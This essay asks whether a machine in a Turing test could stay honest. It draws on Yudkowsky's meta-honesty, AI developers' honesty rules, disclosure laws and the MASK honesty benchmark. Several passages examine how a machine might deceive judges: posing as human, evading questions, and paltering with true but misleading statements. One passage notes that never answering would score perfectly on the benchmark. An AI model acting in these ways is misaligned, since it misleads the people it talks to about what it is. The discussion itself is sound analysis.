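Someone who never wants to say anything false can try refusing to answer whenever the truth must stay hidden. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky examines this strategy in *Meta-Honesty* (2018). He calls it "Glomarization", after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship whose secret mission led the CIA to say that it could neither confirm nor deny the facts. The strategy works only if you give the same reply every time.

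Yudkowsky thinks a policy of always refusing to answer works for some questions. If you always refuse to say which submarines carry nuclear weapons, people understand why, and you don't need to lie. The policy doesn't work for "What were you doing last night?" If you once hid a fugitive, you would have to protect that secret by refusing to describe all your other evenings too, including the ones you spent watching television. If you did this for everything you might one day want to hide, you could hardly answer any questions. The police, who don't know about your policy, would also be unlikely to accept it.

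"Are you a machine?" resembles the submarine question in that it is a single, predictable question that every witness could agree to refuse. But the judge will also ask about breakfast, school and hair, and a machine posing as a person must either invent answers or refuse these questions too. If it won't say anything false, it ends up refusing almost every question about its life.

Yudkowsky's alternative is to be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and to be completely honest about when you would lie. He stresses that a lie isn't acceptable just because you would admit it when asked. In his view, you should be willing to defend each exception in public, and people shouldn't be able to extract the secret itself by asking about your policy.

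A judge could apply this by asking, "If you were a machine in this game, would you admit it?" A human and a machine could both truthfully reply, "No, I'd try to win," without revealing which they were. The judge would also learn that a later "I'm human" provides no evidence either way, because the likelihood ratio is 1 if every human and every machine says it.

Yudkowsky concedes that a lie covered by such a policy is still deception, because listeners don't keep every possibility in mind. The same applies to judges, who may know that a denial proves nothing and still warm to a witness who laughs at the question.

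He also cites seven experiments, with 3,883 participants in total, that complicate the idea that refusing is kinder than lying. Speakers often thought it more ethical to leave information out than to tell a well-meant lie, while listeners often thought the opposite. Unlike a machine's denial, those lies were meant to help the listener, so the result doesn't suggest that judges would rather be lied to. But it does suggest that a refusal may ease the speaker's conscience more than it helps the listener.

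### Rules outside the game

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, rules out even white lies. A business can give Claude another name and personality, and Claude may decline to reveal its instructions, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. The constitution's honesty rules cover sincere assertions, so role-play that the user has set up doesn't count as lying.

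The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec are stricter about omissions than most philosophers. By default, they treat deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a form of lying. But when a user asks about confidential instructions, the model should refuse without confirming or denying what they contain, much as Yudkowsky recommends for questions about submarines.

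Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers whose AI systems interact directly with people to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the article's start date. A chatbot that answered "I'd rather not say" when asked whether it is an AI would not be enough to meet this requirement, because the provider must inform people, not just avoid lying to them.

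California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. A bot that clearly discloses what it is does not break the law. The law would not cover a machine that denied being a machine in a Turing test, because the test involves no sale or election.

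Researchers who measure honesty have had to decide how to score a refusal. The MASK benchmark, released in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, first asks a model neutral questions to establish what it treats as true. It then pressures the model to say something else, for example by giving it the job of defending a company. A reply that contradicts the model's earlier answers counts as a lie, but an evasive reply doesn't, which is consistent with the view that a lie needs a statement. The main score is the share of cases without a lie. A machine that never answered anything would therefore score 100 per cent, so a perfect score doesn't show that a machine ever told the truth.

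### Whether an honest machine could play

A machine that followed Anthropic's rules could probably play Turing's game if the judge knew what the game was. The question "Are you a machine?" would then be part of a role-play that the judge had agreed to. The judge's agreement matters, not just the organisers', because the organisers are the ones who tell the machine to pose as a person. A three-party test would also largely meet the AI Act's aim, since the judge knows from the start that one witness is an AI, though not which one.

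A judge might stop playing and sincerely ask whether they are talking to a machine, perhaps because the conversation has upset them. The machine can't reliably distinguish this from a judge asking the same question as a tactic. Organisers could solve this problem with a button that ends the game, after which the machine must answer truthfully.

If a stricter rule forbade a machine to make false statements even as part of a game, it would have to decline some questions. It could refuse to say what it was or to answer questions about its childhood, and talk truthfully about films or chess. It might even do well in the test if the human witnesses were told to refuse the same questions.

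A machine that says only true things is not necessarily honest in every sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino that week. She replies that Valentino has been ill for the past two weeks, which is true, but she was out with him the night before. Philosophers call a true statement meant to mislead a palter. A machine also palters if it says only true things about chess but chooses them so that the judge will picture a person at the board.
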